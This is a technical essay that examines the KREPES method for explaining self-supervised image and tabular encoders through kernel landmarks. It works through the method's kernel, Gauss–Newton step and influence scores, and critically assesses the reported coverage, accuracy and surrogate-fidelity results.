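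Replacing the matrix-valued kernel with a single number per pair is also easier to justify before training than after. In the one-hidden-layer network, the off-diagonal entry for outputs $r$ and $s$ is an average over neurons that contains the product $w_{mr}w_{ms}$. At initialisation these weights are independent with mean zero, so the entry shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$ and the kernel approaches a scalar times the identity matrix. Training can make the two weights correlated, so the off-diagonal entries may not be small afterwards. Zarvandi and colleagues' scalar kernel omits those entries, so an infinite-width argument doesn't justify it for a trained encoder.

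### What finite networks show

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) test the first claim with labelled data in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*. They drew 1,000 input vectors of length 1 in 15 dimensions and generated their targets from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the infinite-width tangent kernel of a one-hidden-layer network. They trained networks of width 10,000 on two thirds of the points and compared them with several kernel regressions. The table gives the root mean squared error on the remaining points, averaged over 50 trials.

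| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Tangent kernel, with biases | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Tangent kernel, without biases | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Kernel of an untrained network | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The networks' errors were about three times as large as those of regression with the matching tangent kernel, so the networks did not behave like that regression. Adding a layer reduced the network's error by about 7%, but left the kernel's almost unchanged or slightly worse. Even a Laplace kernel, which does not depend on the architecture, had an error of 0.104, closer to the networks' errors than any tangent kernel's was.

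The low error of the tangent kernel with biases is expected because the one-layer version generated the data. The network's high error is more informative, but it has several possible causes. The kernel formula describes training without a time limit, while the one-layer network trained for 3,000 epochs at a small learning rate and may not have finished fitting the directions with small eigenvalues. The comparison uses only test errors, so it doesn't show whether the kernel changed during training. Liu and colleagues also consider it a problem that the kernel of an untrained network predicts so well. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because regression with that kernel does fit the training targets and corresponds to training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network.

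Other work gives more direct reasons to doubt that practical networks keep their initial kernel. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) reports that the limiting kernel stays fixed only under a scaling of the weights that practitioners rarely use. Under the standard scaling, the kernel changes during training, which may be why networks outperform kernel methods. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes the alternative regime, in which the weights must move substantially to produce outputs of ordinary size, so the neurons adapt to the data. Esser and colleagues call kernel approximations inaccurate for finite-width feedforward networks and for transformers. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Chizat and colleagues in which convolutional networks performed worse the closer they came to the constant-kernel regime.

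The kernel after training may predict well even when the initial kernel predicts poorly. *Kernel Reboot* (2026), which studies networks that represent individual images as functions of position, attributes the weakness of infinite-width kernels to their fixed features. According to the paper, a finite-width kernel that depends on the data and the training time can still benefit from learned features. The classifier experiments are consistent with this. The kernel after training did better than the kernel at initialisation in Tsai and colleagues' deletion tests, and Engel and colleagues' surrogates, built on trained kernels, followed their networks fairly closely.

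Those classifiers were trained with labels, which gave the network and its surrogate the same target. Two models trained separately with a self-supervised loss share only the objective, which may have many minima, so it is less safe to assume that they agree. For self-supervised encoders, the relevant evidence is how closely KREPES agrees with the networks that supply its kernels.

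## How KREPES decomposes a self-supervised embedding

KREPES, which Zarvandi and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, finds coefficients by minimising a self-supervised loss over a kernel model. The similarities in that model come from the eNTK of a neural network. The method has five steps:

1. Freeze a trained encoder and compute its eNTK with one random output.
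2. Choose a small set of training examples as landmarks.
3. Start the coefficients at the principal components of the kernel.
4. Move the coefficients by one damped Gauss–Newton step on the self-supervised loss.
5. For a given input, rank the landmarks by their similarity to it times the distance their coefficients moved.

The single step was new in 2026. The earlier version, *Interpretable Kernel Representation Learning at Scale* (Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues, September 2025), fitted the coefficients by gradient descent over many epochs and ranked landmarks by the length of their final coefficients. That ranking can differ from one based on how far the coefficients move. If one coefficient moves from $(1,0)$ to $(1,0.1)$ and another from $(0.1,0)$ to $(0.1,0.5)$, the first is longer at the end, but the second moved five times as far.

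### A similarity from one random output

The full eNTK gives a matrix for each pair of inputs, and KREPES needs a single number. Let $\psi(x)$ be the vector that enters the network's output layer. KREPES replaces that layer with a single output that has random weights $w$, so the network computes $w^\top\psi(x)$, and takes the gradient with respect to all parameters. If $B(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\psi(x)$ with respect to the parameters below the output layer, the kernel is

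$$k(x,x')=\psi(x)^\top\psi(x')+w^\top B(x)B(x')^\top w .$$

The term $\psi(x)^\top\psi(x')$ comes from the gradient with respect to $w$ and the other term from the layers below.

Zarvandi and colleagues justify this shortcut by citing Lee and colleagues (2020), who showed that with a random output layer, the matrix-valued kernel is on average a scalar kernel times the identity. This partly answers the earlier objection that training can correlate the output weights, because the new weights are random whatever training did to the layers below. But the kernel now belongs to an altered network, and KREPES uses one draw of $w$, not the average. *Certified Approximation for Interpretable Representer Landmarks* (Mukherjee, Verma and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much random error using a single draw leaves in each similarity.

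A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons illustrates how the random draw of weights causes the error. In the term from the lower layer, each neuron that is active for both inputs contributes in proportion to its squared output weight. If a query shares one active neuron with each of two landmarks and is otherwise equally similar to both, output weights of 1.5 and 0.5 on those neurons make this term nine times as large for the first landmark as for the second. Averaged over many draws, the two terms would be equal.

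As with the full eNTK, a kernel model with enough terms could reproduce the encoder's features $\psi(x)$, but the later steps don't require it to.

The network that supplies the kernel may also have been trained with a different loss than the one under study. For CIFAR-10, the 2025 version took the kernel from ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet, and used it with Barlow Twins, SimCLR, VICReg and BYOL. Because the kernel is shared, any difference between the objectives must come from the coefficients. Explaining an encoder trained with SimCLR would require computing the kernel from that encoder.

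### Choosing the landmarks

With $m$ landmarks, the model is

$$f(x)=\sum_{l=1}^m a_l\,k(x_l,x)+\gamma,$$

where $a_l\in\mathbb R^h$ is the coefficient of landmark $x_l$, and the constant $\gamma$ captures shifts of the whole embedding that the landmarks can't express. The coefficients form the rows of an $m\times h$ matrix $A$. The CIFAR-10 experiments in the 2025 version used 2,000 landmarks and embeddings of 150 or 250 dimensions, so $A$ had 300,000 or 500,000 entries.

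Zarvandi and colleagues choose landmarks in one of two ways. K-means++ draws the first landmark at random and each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest landmark so far. For examples at positions 0, 1 and 10 on a line, with 0 already chosen, the next landmark is 10 with probability $100/101$. This method spreads the landmarks out, but it measures distance between raw inputs. For photographs, that means comparing pixels and ignoring what the encoder has learned about which images are alike.

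The alternative uses the kernel. The leverage score of example $j$ is

$$\ell_j=\big[K(K+\lambda nI)^{-1}\big]_{jj},$$

where $K$ is the kernel matrix of all $n$ examples and $\lambda>0$ is a constant. It is high for examples that the rest of the data represents poorly. Take 99 identical examples and one unrelated example, all with feature vectors of length 1, and set $\lambda n=1$. Each of the identical examples has a leverage score of 0.01 and the unrelated one has a score of 0.5, so sampling in proportion to the scores makes it 50 times as likely to be drawn as any one of the duplicates. The exact inverse is too expensive for large datasets, so KREPES estimates the diagonal from a few random vectors: for each random vector $p$, it solves $(K+\lambda nI)z=p$ and multiplies $p$ and $Kz$ entry by entry. The average of these products approaches the diagonal.

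For self-supervised losses, each landmark is paired with its augmented view. In their 2025 formula for Barlow Twins, Zarvandi and colleagues compare original images with original landmarks and augmented images with augmented landmarks, using the same coefficients for both. Sharing coefficients prevents weight from shifting between the two views of one landmark, a source of instability in the exact kernel models, but weight can still shift between near-duplicate landmarks.

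### Starting at the principal components

Let $K_{mm}$ be the kernel matrix among the landmarks, with its $h$ largest eigenvalues on the diagonal of $\Lambda_h$ and the matching eigenvectors as the columns of $U_h$. KREPES starts from

$$A_0=U_h(\Lambda_h+\epsilon I)^{-1/2},\qquad\gamma_0=0,$$

where the small constant $\epsilon$ avoids division by zero. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the landmarks' starting embeddings are the rows of $K_{mm}A_0=U_h\Lambda_h^{1/2}$. Their inner products reproduce $K_{mm}$ as closely as $h$ dimensions allow. The starting embedding is therefore a form of kernel PCA, and it depends on neither the augmentations nor the self-supervised loss.

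Suppose that there are two landmarks, each with similarity 1 to itself and 0.6 to the other. The eigenvalues of $K_{mm}$ are 1.6 and 0.4, and the starting coefficients are

$$a_1=(0.559,\,1.118),\qquad a_2=(0.559,\,-1.118).$$

The embedding of a query with similarities 0.8 and 0.3 to the landmarks starts at $(0.615,\,0.559)$. Each coefficient vector has length 1.25, so the first landmark contributes a vector of length 1.0 to this embedding and the second contributes one of length 0.375.

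If the kernel comes from a well-trained network, this starting embedding may already separate the data well. Training then only corrects it, by an amount that depends on the loss. If the landmarks were the entire dataset, the kernel were centred, and augmentation left every image unchanged, the coordinates of the starting embedding would be uncorrelated with each other and perfectly correlated across views. This would minimise the Barlow Twins loss, so its gradient would be zero and no landmark would move. SimCLR would generally still move the coefficients to push different images apart. In practice, augmentation changes the images and the landmarks are only a sample, so Barlow Twins also moves the landmarks. But its displacements mainly reflect those departures from the ideal case, whereas SimCLR's also reflect the repulsion between images. The lengths of displacements under the two losses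 are therefore not directly comparable.

### The Gauss–Newton step

Gradient descent moves each coefficient in proportion to its gradient. Newton's method also uses the curvature of the loss, given by the Hessian with respect to all $mh$ coefficients, to take longer steps where the curvature is low and shorter steps where it is high. For self-supervised losses, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, in which case a Newton step can increase the loss.

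The Gauss–Newton method avoids this by splitting the loss into two stages. The coefficients determine some intermediate quantities $u$, such as correlations or similarities, and a simpler function $c$ turns these into the loss, so $\mathcal L(A)=c(u(A))$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $u$ with respect to the coefficients and $Q$ the Hessian of $c$ with respect to $u$. The exact Hessian is

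$$\nabla^2\mathcal L=J^\top QJ+\sum_j\frac{\partial c}{\partial u_j}\,\nabla^2u_j .$$

Gauss–Newton keeps $J^\top QJ$ and drops the sum. For the choices of $c$ in KREPES, $Q$ has no negative eigenvalues, so neither does $J^\top QJ$. Adding a multiple $\mu>0$ of the identity, called damping, makes the matrix invertible. The step is then

$$\mathrm{vec}(\Delta A)=-\big(J^\top QJ+\mu I\big)^{-1}\,\mathrm{vec}\big(\nabla\mathcal L(A_0)\big),$$

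where $\mathrm{vec}$ stacks the entries of a matrix into one long vector, and $J$ and $Q$ take their values at $A_0$.

A one-coefficient example shows what the approximation and the damping do. Let the loss be $(a^2-1)^2$, which the simplified Barlow Twins loss can produce, and let the starting point be $a=0.4$, where the loss is 0.71. The gradient there is $-1.344$, and the minimum at $a=1$ lies to the right.

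| Step | Curvature | New $a$ | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | −2.08 | −0.25 | 0.88 |
| Gauss–Newton, no damping | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| Gauss–Newton, damping 1 | 2.28 | 0.99 | 0.0004 |

Newton's method steps uphill here because the exact curvature is negative. The Gauss–Newton step always points downhill, but without damping it overshoots so far here that the loss rises.

Damping can also change which landmarks rank highest. Suppose two coefficients don't interact. The first has a gradient of length 1 and a curvature of 9, and the second has a gradient of length 0.5 and a curvature of 0. With damping 1, they move by 0.1 and 0.5. With damping 100, they move by about 0.009 and 0.005, so the order reverses.

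With 500,000 coefficients, the curvature matrix would have $2.5\times10^{11}$ entries and take up a terabyte at four bytes each. KREPES therefore uses conjugate gradients, an iterative method that solves the equation using only products of the matrix with vectors. To multiply $J^\top QJ$ by a vector $v$, KREPES first uses automatic differentiation to compute $Jv$, the change in the intermediate quantities when the coefficients move along $v$. It then multiplies the result by $Q$ and uses backpropagation to multiply by $J^\top$, without storing $J$ or the full matrix.

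The first iteration of conjugate gradients, starting from zero, gives a multiple of the negative gradient, and later iterations use more of the curvature. In Mukherjee and colleagues' reimplementation of KREPES, the solver never reached a tight tolerance, so the displacements can depend on when the solver stops as well as on the damping.

### What the curvature includes for each loss

The losses differ in their intermediate quantities, so Gauss–Newton drops different parts of their curvature.

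| Loss | Curvature that the step keeps | Curvature that the step drops |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | First derivatives of the correlations | Curvature of the correlations, weighted by their errors |
| SimCLR | Response of the softmax to changes in the similarities | Curvature of the similarities |
| VICReg | All of the invariance term; first derivatives of the covariances | Curvature of the covariances; all of the variance term |
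| BYOL | First derivatives of the normalised predictions | Curvature of the predictions; all derivatives through the target |

**Barlow Twins.** Zarvandi and colleagues write the loss as a sum of squared residuals, $\|r\|^2$. The residuals are $C_{ii}-1$ on the diagonal of the correlation matrix and $\sqrt\lambda\,C_{ij}$ off it, where $\lambda$ is the loss's off-diagonal weight. The exact Hessian is

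$$2J_r^\top J_r+2\sum_i r_i\,\nabla^2r_i ,$$

where $J_r$ contains the derivatives of the residuals, and Gauss–Newton keeps only $2J_r^\top J_r$. The dropped part is small if the residuals are small or nearly linear in the coefficients. That is most plausible near a good solution, but KREPES takes its only step at the start. The approximation is best when the principal components already nearly satisfy the objective, in which case the landmarks also move least.

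**SimCLR.** For each view, the loss is a classification problem in which the other views are the classes and the view's partner is the correct one. Let $p_i$ be the vector of softmax probabilities for view $i$. The corresponding block of $Q$ is

$$Q_i=\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top .$$

With two candidates at probability 0.5 each, the diagonal entries are 0.25. At 0.99 and 0.01 they are 0.0099, so a view that the model already matches confidently adds almost no curvature. The dropped part arises because the similarities are cosines, which are not linear in the coefficients. It is weighted by the gap between $p_i$ and the correct answer, which may be large at the start.

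SimCLR's step also avoids one of the ambiguities of exact kernel models. Rotating all embeddings together leaves SimCLR's similarities unchanged, so neither the gradient nor the damped step has a component along a small rotation of $A_0$. Starting from a rotated $A_0$ would rotate every displacement without changing its length, so a landmark's score doesn't depend on an arbitrary rotation, whereas it could after a long fit that drifts away from its start. The VICReg loss does change under rotation, as does the Barlow Twins loss at its usual off-diagonal weight, so their scores can depend on having started along the principal axes.

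VICReg's invariance term is the squared difference between the embeddings of the two views. This difference is linear in the coefficients, so Gauss–Newton gives the term's exact curvature. The covariance residuals are quadratic in the coefficients, so Gauss–Newton drops the part of the covariance term's curvature that is weighted by the covariances.

KREPES assigns zero curvature to the variance term $\max(0,\gamma-S)$, where $S$ is the standard deviation of one coordinate (slightly increased by $\epsilon$) and $\gamma$ is here the target value from the VICReg loss. The term is piecewise linear in $S$, so its second derivative with respect to $S$ is zero except at the corner. Zarvandi and colleagues point out that its exact curvature with respect to the coefficients can be nonzero, because $S$ is not linear in them. Since $S$ is convex in the coefficients, the omitted curvature is zero or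 negative where the penalty is active, so including it could make the matrix indefinite.

The variance term still contributes to the gradient, so the step responds to coordinates that vary too little. But only the curvature of the other two terms and the damping limit how far the step expands those coordinates. If the gradient in some direction is 0.5 and the other terms have a curvature of 0.01, the step is 25 with damping 0.01 and about 4.5 with damping 0.1. A single step can't account for the penalty disappearing once the standard deviation reaches its target.

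**BYOL.** The residual is the difference between the normalised prediction from one view and the target, which is the normalised embedding of the other view. The loss is the sum of squared residuals in both directions. In the original BYOL, the target comes from a slowly changing copy of the network. In KREPES, the same coefficients produce the prediction and the target, and a stop-gradient makes automatic differentiation treat the target as a constant.

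The stop-gradient changes the curvature as well as the gradient. Suppose that increasing a coefficient by 1 increases both the prediction and the target by 1. The residual doesn't change, so an ordinary derivative would be zero and add no curvature. With the stop-gradient, the derivative is 1 and the curvature is 2. The step is therefore computed as if moving both views together changed their agreement, which it doesn't.

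### The influence score

Let $\Delta a_l$ be the displacement of landmark $l$'s coefficient. Its contribution to the change in the embedding of $x$ is the vector $k(x_l,x)\,\Delta a_l$, and KREPES scores the landmark by the length of this vector:

$$I_l(x)=\|k(x_l,x)\,\Delta a_l\|=k(x_l,x)\,\|\Delta a_l\| .$$

This has the product form that Tsai and colleagues derived from their axioms.

In the example with two landmarks, suppose the first coefficient moves a distance of 0.1 and the second a distance of 0.5. The first landmark has a similarity of 0.8 to the query, so it scores 0.08. The second has a similarity of only 0.3 but scores 0.15, so it ranks higher. Yet the first landmark contributes far more to the embedding. Its coefficient started with a length of 1.25 and is still at least 1.15 long, so its contribution has a length of at least 0.92. The second landmark's contribution has a length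 of at most 0.525, whatever direction its coefficient moved in. The influence score ranks landmarks by how much the step changed their contributions, so a landmark that dominates the embedding can still have a score near zero.

The second equality in the formula holds only if the similarity is not negative. An eNTK can take negative values, because training on one input can move the output for another in the opposite direction. Mukherjee and colleagues define the score as the signed product on the right. A landmark with similarity $-0.8$ and a displacement of length 0.5 therefore scores $-0.4$ and ranks last in the example, although the vector it contributes has length 0.4, which would rank it first.

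The score also ignores the direction of the contribution. Suppose two landmarks both have a similarity of 0.5 to the query, and their displacements are $(0.4,0)$ and $(-0.4,0)$. Each scores 0.2, so both may appear at the top of the list, but their contributions, $(0.2,0)$ and $(-0.2,0)$, add up to zero. A list of top landmarks therefore can't show how much of the embedding's movement those landmarks account for. Measuring that requires adding their contributions as vectors and comparing the sum with the total movement.

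### Directions that stand for concepts

The concept-conditioned score keeps the sign by measuring contributions along one chosen direction. Zarvandi and colleagues find this direction using concept activation vectors, a method Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. For the concept "sea", they collected 500 images from the sea class of the CIFAR-100 image dataset and 200 images of cats, dogs, horses, trucks and automobiles. They embedded all the images and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept vector $v_c$ is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and it points from the other images towards the sea images.

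The score of landmark $l$ for the concept, and the total over a set $R$ of the $N$ landmarks with the highest influence scores, are

$$I_l(x;v_c)=k(x_l,x)\,\langle\Delta a_l,v_c\rangle,\qquad \Psi(x;v_c)=\sum_{l\in R}I_l(x;v_c).$$

A positive score means the landmark's displacement moved the query towards the concept. If $v_c=(1,0)$, the two landmarks that cancelled above score $0.2$ and $-0.2$, which correctly sum to zero. If $R$ contained every landmark, $\Psi$ would be the whole movement along $v_c$, apart from any change in the constant $\gamma$. If $R$ contains only the top few landmarks, the omitted ones could outweigh or reverse the total.

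In 2025, the concept score was instead the influence score multiplied by $\langle f(x_l),v_c\rangle$, which measures how far the landmark's own embedding points towards the concept. This score can have the opposite sign to the 2026 score. For example, suppose a landmark's embedding points towards the concept at $(1,0)$, its coefficient is $(-0.4,0)$ and its similarity to the query is 0.5. Its 2025 score is $+0.2$, although its term pushes the query away from the concept. The 2026 score reflects the landmark's effect in the sum rather than its resemblance to the concept, so it is $-0.2$ if the landmark's displacement is also $(-0.4,0)$.

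Concept scores need more human input than influence scores, since someone has to choose the positive and negative examples. The resulting direction can reflect any difference between the two groups. In the "sea" example, all the negatives show animals or vehicles, so the classifier could rely on the colour blue or on the lack of a central object. The 2026 paper introduces a third metric, the Feature Alignment Gap, which, like the other two, is meant to measure how transparent the learned representations are.

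### What the score explains

Adding up all the contributions gives the exact change in the surrogate's embedding between the starting coefficients and the fitted ones:

$$f(x)-f_0(x)=\sum_{l=1}^m k(x_l,x)\,\Delta a_l+\Delta\gamma,$$

where $f_0$ is the surrogate at its principal-component start. Mukherjee and colleagues state this identity for their own version of the method, including the change $\Delta\gamma$ in the constant, which belongs to no landmark. KREPES thus explains how the self-supervised loss shifts a refitted surrogate away from its start. The starting embedding $f_0(x)$ is also a sum over landmarks, but the influence score leaves it out.

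This claim is narrower than the one Zarvandi and colleagues make in their lay summary, that KREPES traces an AI's "internal logic" back to specific training examples. The encoder did not use these landmarks or coefficients to compute its embedding, and it did not start from the principal components of its own tangent kernel.

A high score does not mean that the landmark's own data had a large effect on training either. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the embedding of training input $x_i$. The gradient for landmark $l$'s coefficient is

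$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial a_l}=\sum_{i=1}^n k(x_l,x_i)\,g_i ,$$

so every training image that resembles the landmark helps to move its coefficient. Suppose that 1,000 images have a similarity of 0.5 to a landmark, and that each has the same derivative, of length 0.001. Together they contribute 0.5 to the landmark's gradient. If the landmark has a similarity of 1 to itself and the same derivative, its own contribution is 0.001, or about 0.2% of the total. Removing that image from the loss but keeping its term in the sum would hardly change its displacement. The landmark stands for a neighbourhood of the data, which may still be useful to know, but the score gives the credit to one image.

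Zarvandi and colleagues relate their step to influence functions. For Barlow Twins, they consider what happens when a small share $\epsilon$ of the data distribution moves to one image $z$. In their derivation, the loss depends on the data through a matrix $C$ of average products between the two views' coordinates. That matrix becomes $(1-\epsilon)C+\epsilon C_z$, where $C_z$ is the same matrix for $z$ alone. The influence of $z$ is then the derivative of the optimal parameters with respect to $\epsilon$:

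$$\mathrm{IF}(z)=-H^{-1}\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\nabla\mathcal L\Big|_{\epsilon=0},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at the optimum and the gradient is taken at the original optimal parameters. This shows that influence functions make sense for a loss that isn't a sum over separate examples.

Like the influence function, the KREPES step multiplies a gradient by an inverse curvature matrix. The influence function is computed for a single image $z$, starting from an optimum, where the total gradient is zero. The KREPES step starts away from an optimum and uses the total gradient rather than one image's.

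Unlike the size of a Gauss–Newton step, an example's influence doesn't depend on how far the parameters start from the solution. Suppose we estimate an average by minimizing the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-\bar x)^2$, where the data have the average $\bar x=2$. From $\theta=0$, an undamped Gauss–Newton step moves $\theta$ by 2, whichever example we consider. An example with the value 5 has an influence of $5-2=3$, and an example with the value 2 has none. If $\theta$ starts at 2, the step is zero, but the influence of the first example is still 3.

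Mukherjee and colleagues are more careful about their own score, which uses the same formula with displacements from a longer fit. They warn against interpreting it, without a further argument, as a Gauss–Newton response or as the effect of leaving out an example and retraining.

### Fitting the encoder's embedding directly

If the aim is to explain the encoder's own embedding, one can use the same kernel and landmarks to fit that embedding by regression. With $e(x)$ for the encoder's embedding, this means choosing coefficients $b_l$ and a constant $c$ that minimise

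$$\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\|e(x_i)-\sum_{l=1}^m b_l\,k(x_l,x_i)-c\Big\|^2$$

plus a penalty on their size. This is ridge regression, which has a closed-form solution and needs neither a principal-component start nor a Gauss–Newton step. Its terms add up to an approximation of the encoder's embedding, and the error on new inputs shows directly how good that approximation is. If the regression explains 95% of the variance in the encoder's embeddings of held-out images, the sum leaves out 5%.

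The drawback of fitting to the encoder's outputs is that the self-supervised loss no longer appears in the fit. In KREPES, the loss directly determines the displacements, but their sum may not resemble the encoder's embedding. Neither method measures the effect of removing an image from the encoder's training data.

One could also test how closely a fitted KREPES model matches the encoder by checking how well a linear map predicts the encoder's embeddings from the KREPES embeddings on held-out inputs. Similar classification accuracy is weaker evidence of a match, but a large difference in accuracy shows that the embeddings differ. In the 2025 experiments with Barlow Twins, a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 was 30 percentage points more accurate with KREPES embeddings than with the network's.

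## What KREPES found about the objectives

KREPES found that the objectives differ most clearly in class coverage on CIFAR-10, which is the number of top-ranked landmarks needed to include all ten classes. Zarvandi and colleagues report class coverage in the 2025 and 2026 versions of their work, along with the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the embeddings.

| Objective | Family | Coverage, 2025 | Accuracy, 2025 | Coverage, 2026 |
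|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | non-contrastive | 12 | 90.31% | 12 |
| VICReg | non-contrastive | 18 | 89.88% | 18 |
| BYOL | non-contrastive | 27 | 88.76% | 26 |
| SimCLR | contrastive | 25 | 89.54% | 27 |
| Spectral contrastive | contrastive | 81 | 87.95% | 81 |

The 2026 accuracies include 91.18% for Barlow Twins, 90.56% for BYOL, 90.36% for SimCLR and 89.75% for the spectral contrastive loss. In 2025, Zarvandi and colleagues observed that objectives with better coverage also produced more accurate embeddings. They found it remarkable that models trained without labels prioritized landmarks from different classes.

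If the landmarks include equally many images of each class, a random order needs about 29 landmarks on average to cover all ten classes, with a median of 27. BYOL and SimCLR therefore do about as well as a random order. A random order would match or beat VICReg's 18 about 13% of the time, but Barlow Twins' 12 only about 0.6% of the time. It would need 81 or more, as the spectral contrastive loss does, about 0.2% of the time. So only Barlow Twins and the spectral contrastive loss clearly differ from chance, with Barlow Twins needing fewer landmarks and the spectral contrastive loss needing more.

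Even the 81 is hard to interpret, because coverage depends entirely on when the last class appears. The top landmarks might come mostly from a few classes, or they might be well mixed except for one missing class. A high number would also be less surprising if the landmark sample included few images of that class. Counting the classes among the top 50 landmarks would distinguish these cases.

In the 2026 results, all three non-contrastive objectives rank ahead of both contrastive ones. A random order of five objectives would produce this split one time in ten. The split depends on a single landmark, since BYOL needs 26 and SimCLR 27, and in the 2025 results SimCLR ranked ahead of BYOL. The two contrastive objectives are 54 landmarks apart, so coverage separates them far more than it separates the two families. Mukherjee and colleagues got a different order when they reimplemented the method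 on MNIST and on Adult, a set of census records.

Coverage also requires class labels, so it can't help someone compare encoders on data that nobody has labelled.

### How much of the order comes from the objective

The objectives differ so little in accuracy that other choices can reverse their order. In the 2026 version, Barlow Twins leads SimCLR on CIFAR-10 by 0.82 percentage points when the coefficients start at the principal components. When they start at random values, SimCLR leads by 0.11 points (90.12% to 90.01%).

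On MNIST the order is quite different. Zarvandi and colleagues tried three ways of choosing landmarks, with these accuracies:

| Landmark selection | Spectral contrastive | SimCLR | Barlow Twins | VICReg | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 94.22% | 95.35% | 94.95% | 90.18% | 79.53% |
| K-means++ | 97.99% | 98.90% | 97.41% | 89.57% | 84.68% |
| Leverage scores | 98.09% | 95.75% | 97.95% | 89.69% | 85.30% |

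The spectral contrastive loss, which came last on CIFAR-10, beats Barlow Twins with two of the three selection methods. SimCLR has the highest accuracy of the five with k-means++ but is third with leverage scores. Kernel PCA, which uses neither augmentation nor a self-supervised loss, reaches 97.62% with k-means++ landmarks, slightly above Barlow Twins. These results are hard to reconcile with a general advantage for non-contrastive objectives.

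The choice of optimiser can matter more than the choice of loss. On CoverType, a dataset of terrain measurements with seven types of forest cover as classes, Barlow Twins reached 68.83% and SimCLR 52.67% in the 2025 experiments without curvature information. When the optimiser used the Gauss–Newton curvature, SimCLR reached 75.17% and Barlow Twins 70.93%. In 2026 the two were nearly level, at 85.16% for SimCLR and 85.82% for Barlow Twins. Other parts of the setup may have changed between the two versions, but the 2025 results alone show that a 16-point difference between objectives can come mostly from how well one of them was optimised.

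Zarvandi and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so we can't directly estimate how much coverage or accuracy varies by chance. In 2025 they tried only three or four settings of the loss parameters for each objective and dataset, and chose among them by a classifier's accuracy on labelled validation data. They acknowledge that this compromises the self-supervised training. The labels also influenced which model's landmarks they examined.

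It is also puzzling that some results match across the two versions, even though the 2026 version changed both the fitting procedure and the ranking rule. Three of the five coverage numbers are identical, and all 24 MNIST accuracies in the comparison of landmark selection methods agree to two decimal places.

Identical coverage numbers could mean that the rankings are very stable. This is much less plausible for the MNIST accuracies, because two different fitting procedures are very unlikely to agree to a hundredth of a percentage point in 24 cases. Those figures probably come from the earlier runs. Other results changed, including the accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CoverType, so it is unclear which of the unchanged numbers describe the one-step method. The two versions therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the coverage order.

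### Comparing the surrogate with the network

The coverage results describe the surrogate, so their relevance to the encoder depends on how similar the two are. In 2025, Zarvandi and colleagues compared the accuracy of KREPES with that of the neural network whose architecture supplied the kernel. For tabular data, the network had about 5 million parameters, with residual blocks and self-attention. For CIFAR-10, it was the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-34. In each case, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings using 10% of the labels. The table gives the accuracy of KREPES minus that of the network, in percentage points.

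| Dataset | Barlow Twins | SimCLR | VICReg | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | +0.06 | −0.12 | +1.12 | +0.26 |
| Higgs (simulated particle collisions) | −0.03 | −1.10 | +11.23 | −1.23 |
| CoverType (terrain) | −2.39 | +7.07 | +2.77 | −2.05 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | +30.30 | +36.90 | +48.38 | +38.51 |

On Adult, KREPES and the network are almost equally accurate. On CIFAR-10, where the coverage results come from, KREPES's accuracy stays between 88.8% and 90.3% whatever the loss, while the network's ranges from 41.5% to 60.0%. This gap is so large that their embeddings must differ substantially. All four KREPES models use the same ImageNet kernel, which probably explains most of their accuracy. If the ImageNet pretraining used labels, as it usually does for this architecture, those labels also affect the similarities in an explanation that is supposed to be label-free.

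For Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg, the 2026 version adds a comparison by Kendall's $\tau$, the rank correlation that Engel and colleagues used for classifiers. This comparison also uses class probabilities from a classifier trained on the embeddings, so neither $\tau$ nor the accuracy gap compares the embeddings directly.

The difference can be large. Suppose the network's embedding is $(s,t)$ and the surrogate's is $(s,u)$, where $s$ determines the class and $s$, $t$ and $u$ are unrelated and have equal variance. Classifiers that use only $s$ will give identical probabilities, so $\tau$ is 1. But the surrogate can predict only half the variance of the network's embedding, because it contains no information about $t$. If $t$ recorded the background of a photograph, for example, the surrogate couldn't explain why the network places two photographs with similar backgrounds close together.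 Fitting a linear map from the surrogate's embedding to the network's would show that half the variance is unexplained.

The $\tau$ comparison does not include BYOL or the spectral contrastive loss. It therefore provides no evidence that the surrogate follows an encoder trained with the spectral contrastive loss, which has by far the most unusual coverage.

### Removing ten landmarks

For the same three objectives, Zarvandi and colleagues removed ten highly ranked landmarks and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell. According to a summary by Mukherjee and colleagues, it fell more than it did when random landmarks were removed. The ranking therefore identifies terms that matter to the surrogate's output.

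But random landmarks are an easy baseline to beat. Suppose a query has a similarity of 0.8 to each of its ten closest landmarks and 0.05 to a typical one. If all the coefficients have the same length, the ten closest landmarks make contributions 16 times as large as ten typical ones, so removing them takes away more. This would happen even if the self-supervised loss had no effect on the ranking. A better comparison would be with the ten landmarks that have the highest kernel similarity to the query, ignoring displacement. If removing those did as much damage, the displacements would add nothing to the explanation.

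Deleting a landmark removes its whole coefficient, including the part from the principal-component start, whereas the influence score measures only the change from that start. A large fall in confidence could therefore come from the starting embedding, which is the same for all objectives that share a kernel. To test the score, one could reset the ten coefficients to their starting values and leave the rest of the fitted model unchanged.

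### Landmarks that share the query's label

On Adult and CoverType, Zarvandi and colleagues also measured how often the top landmarks share the query's label, and compared this with how often the query's nearest neighbours do. Nearest neighbours are a more demanding baseline than random landmarks, because an explanation should presumably offer more than a list of similar records.

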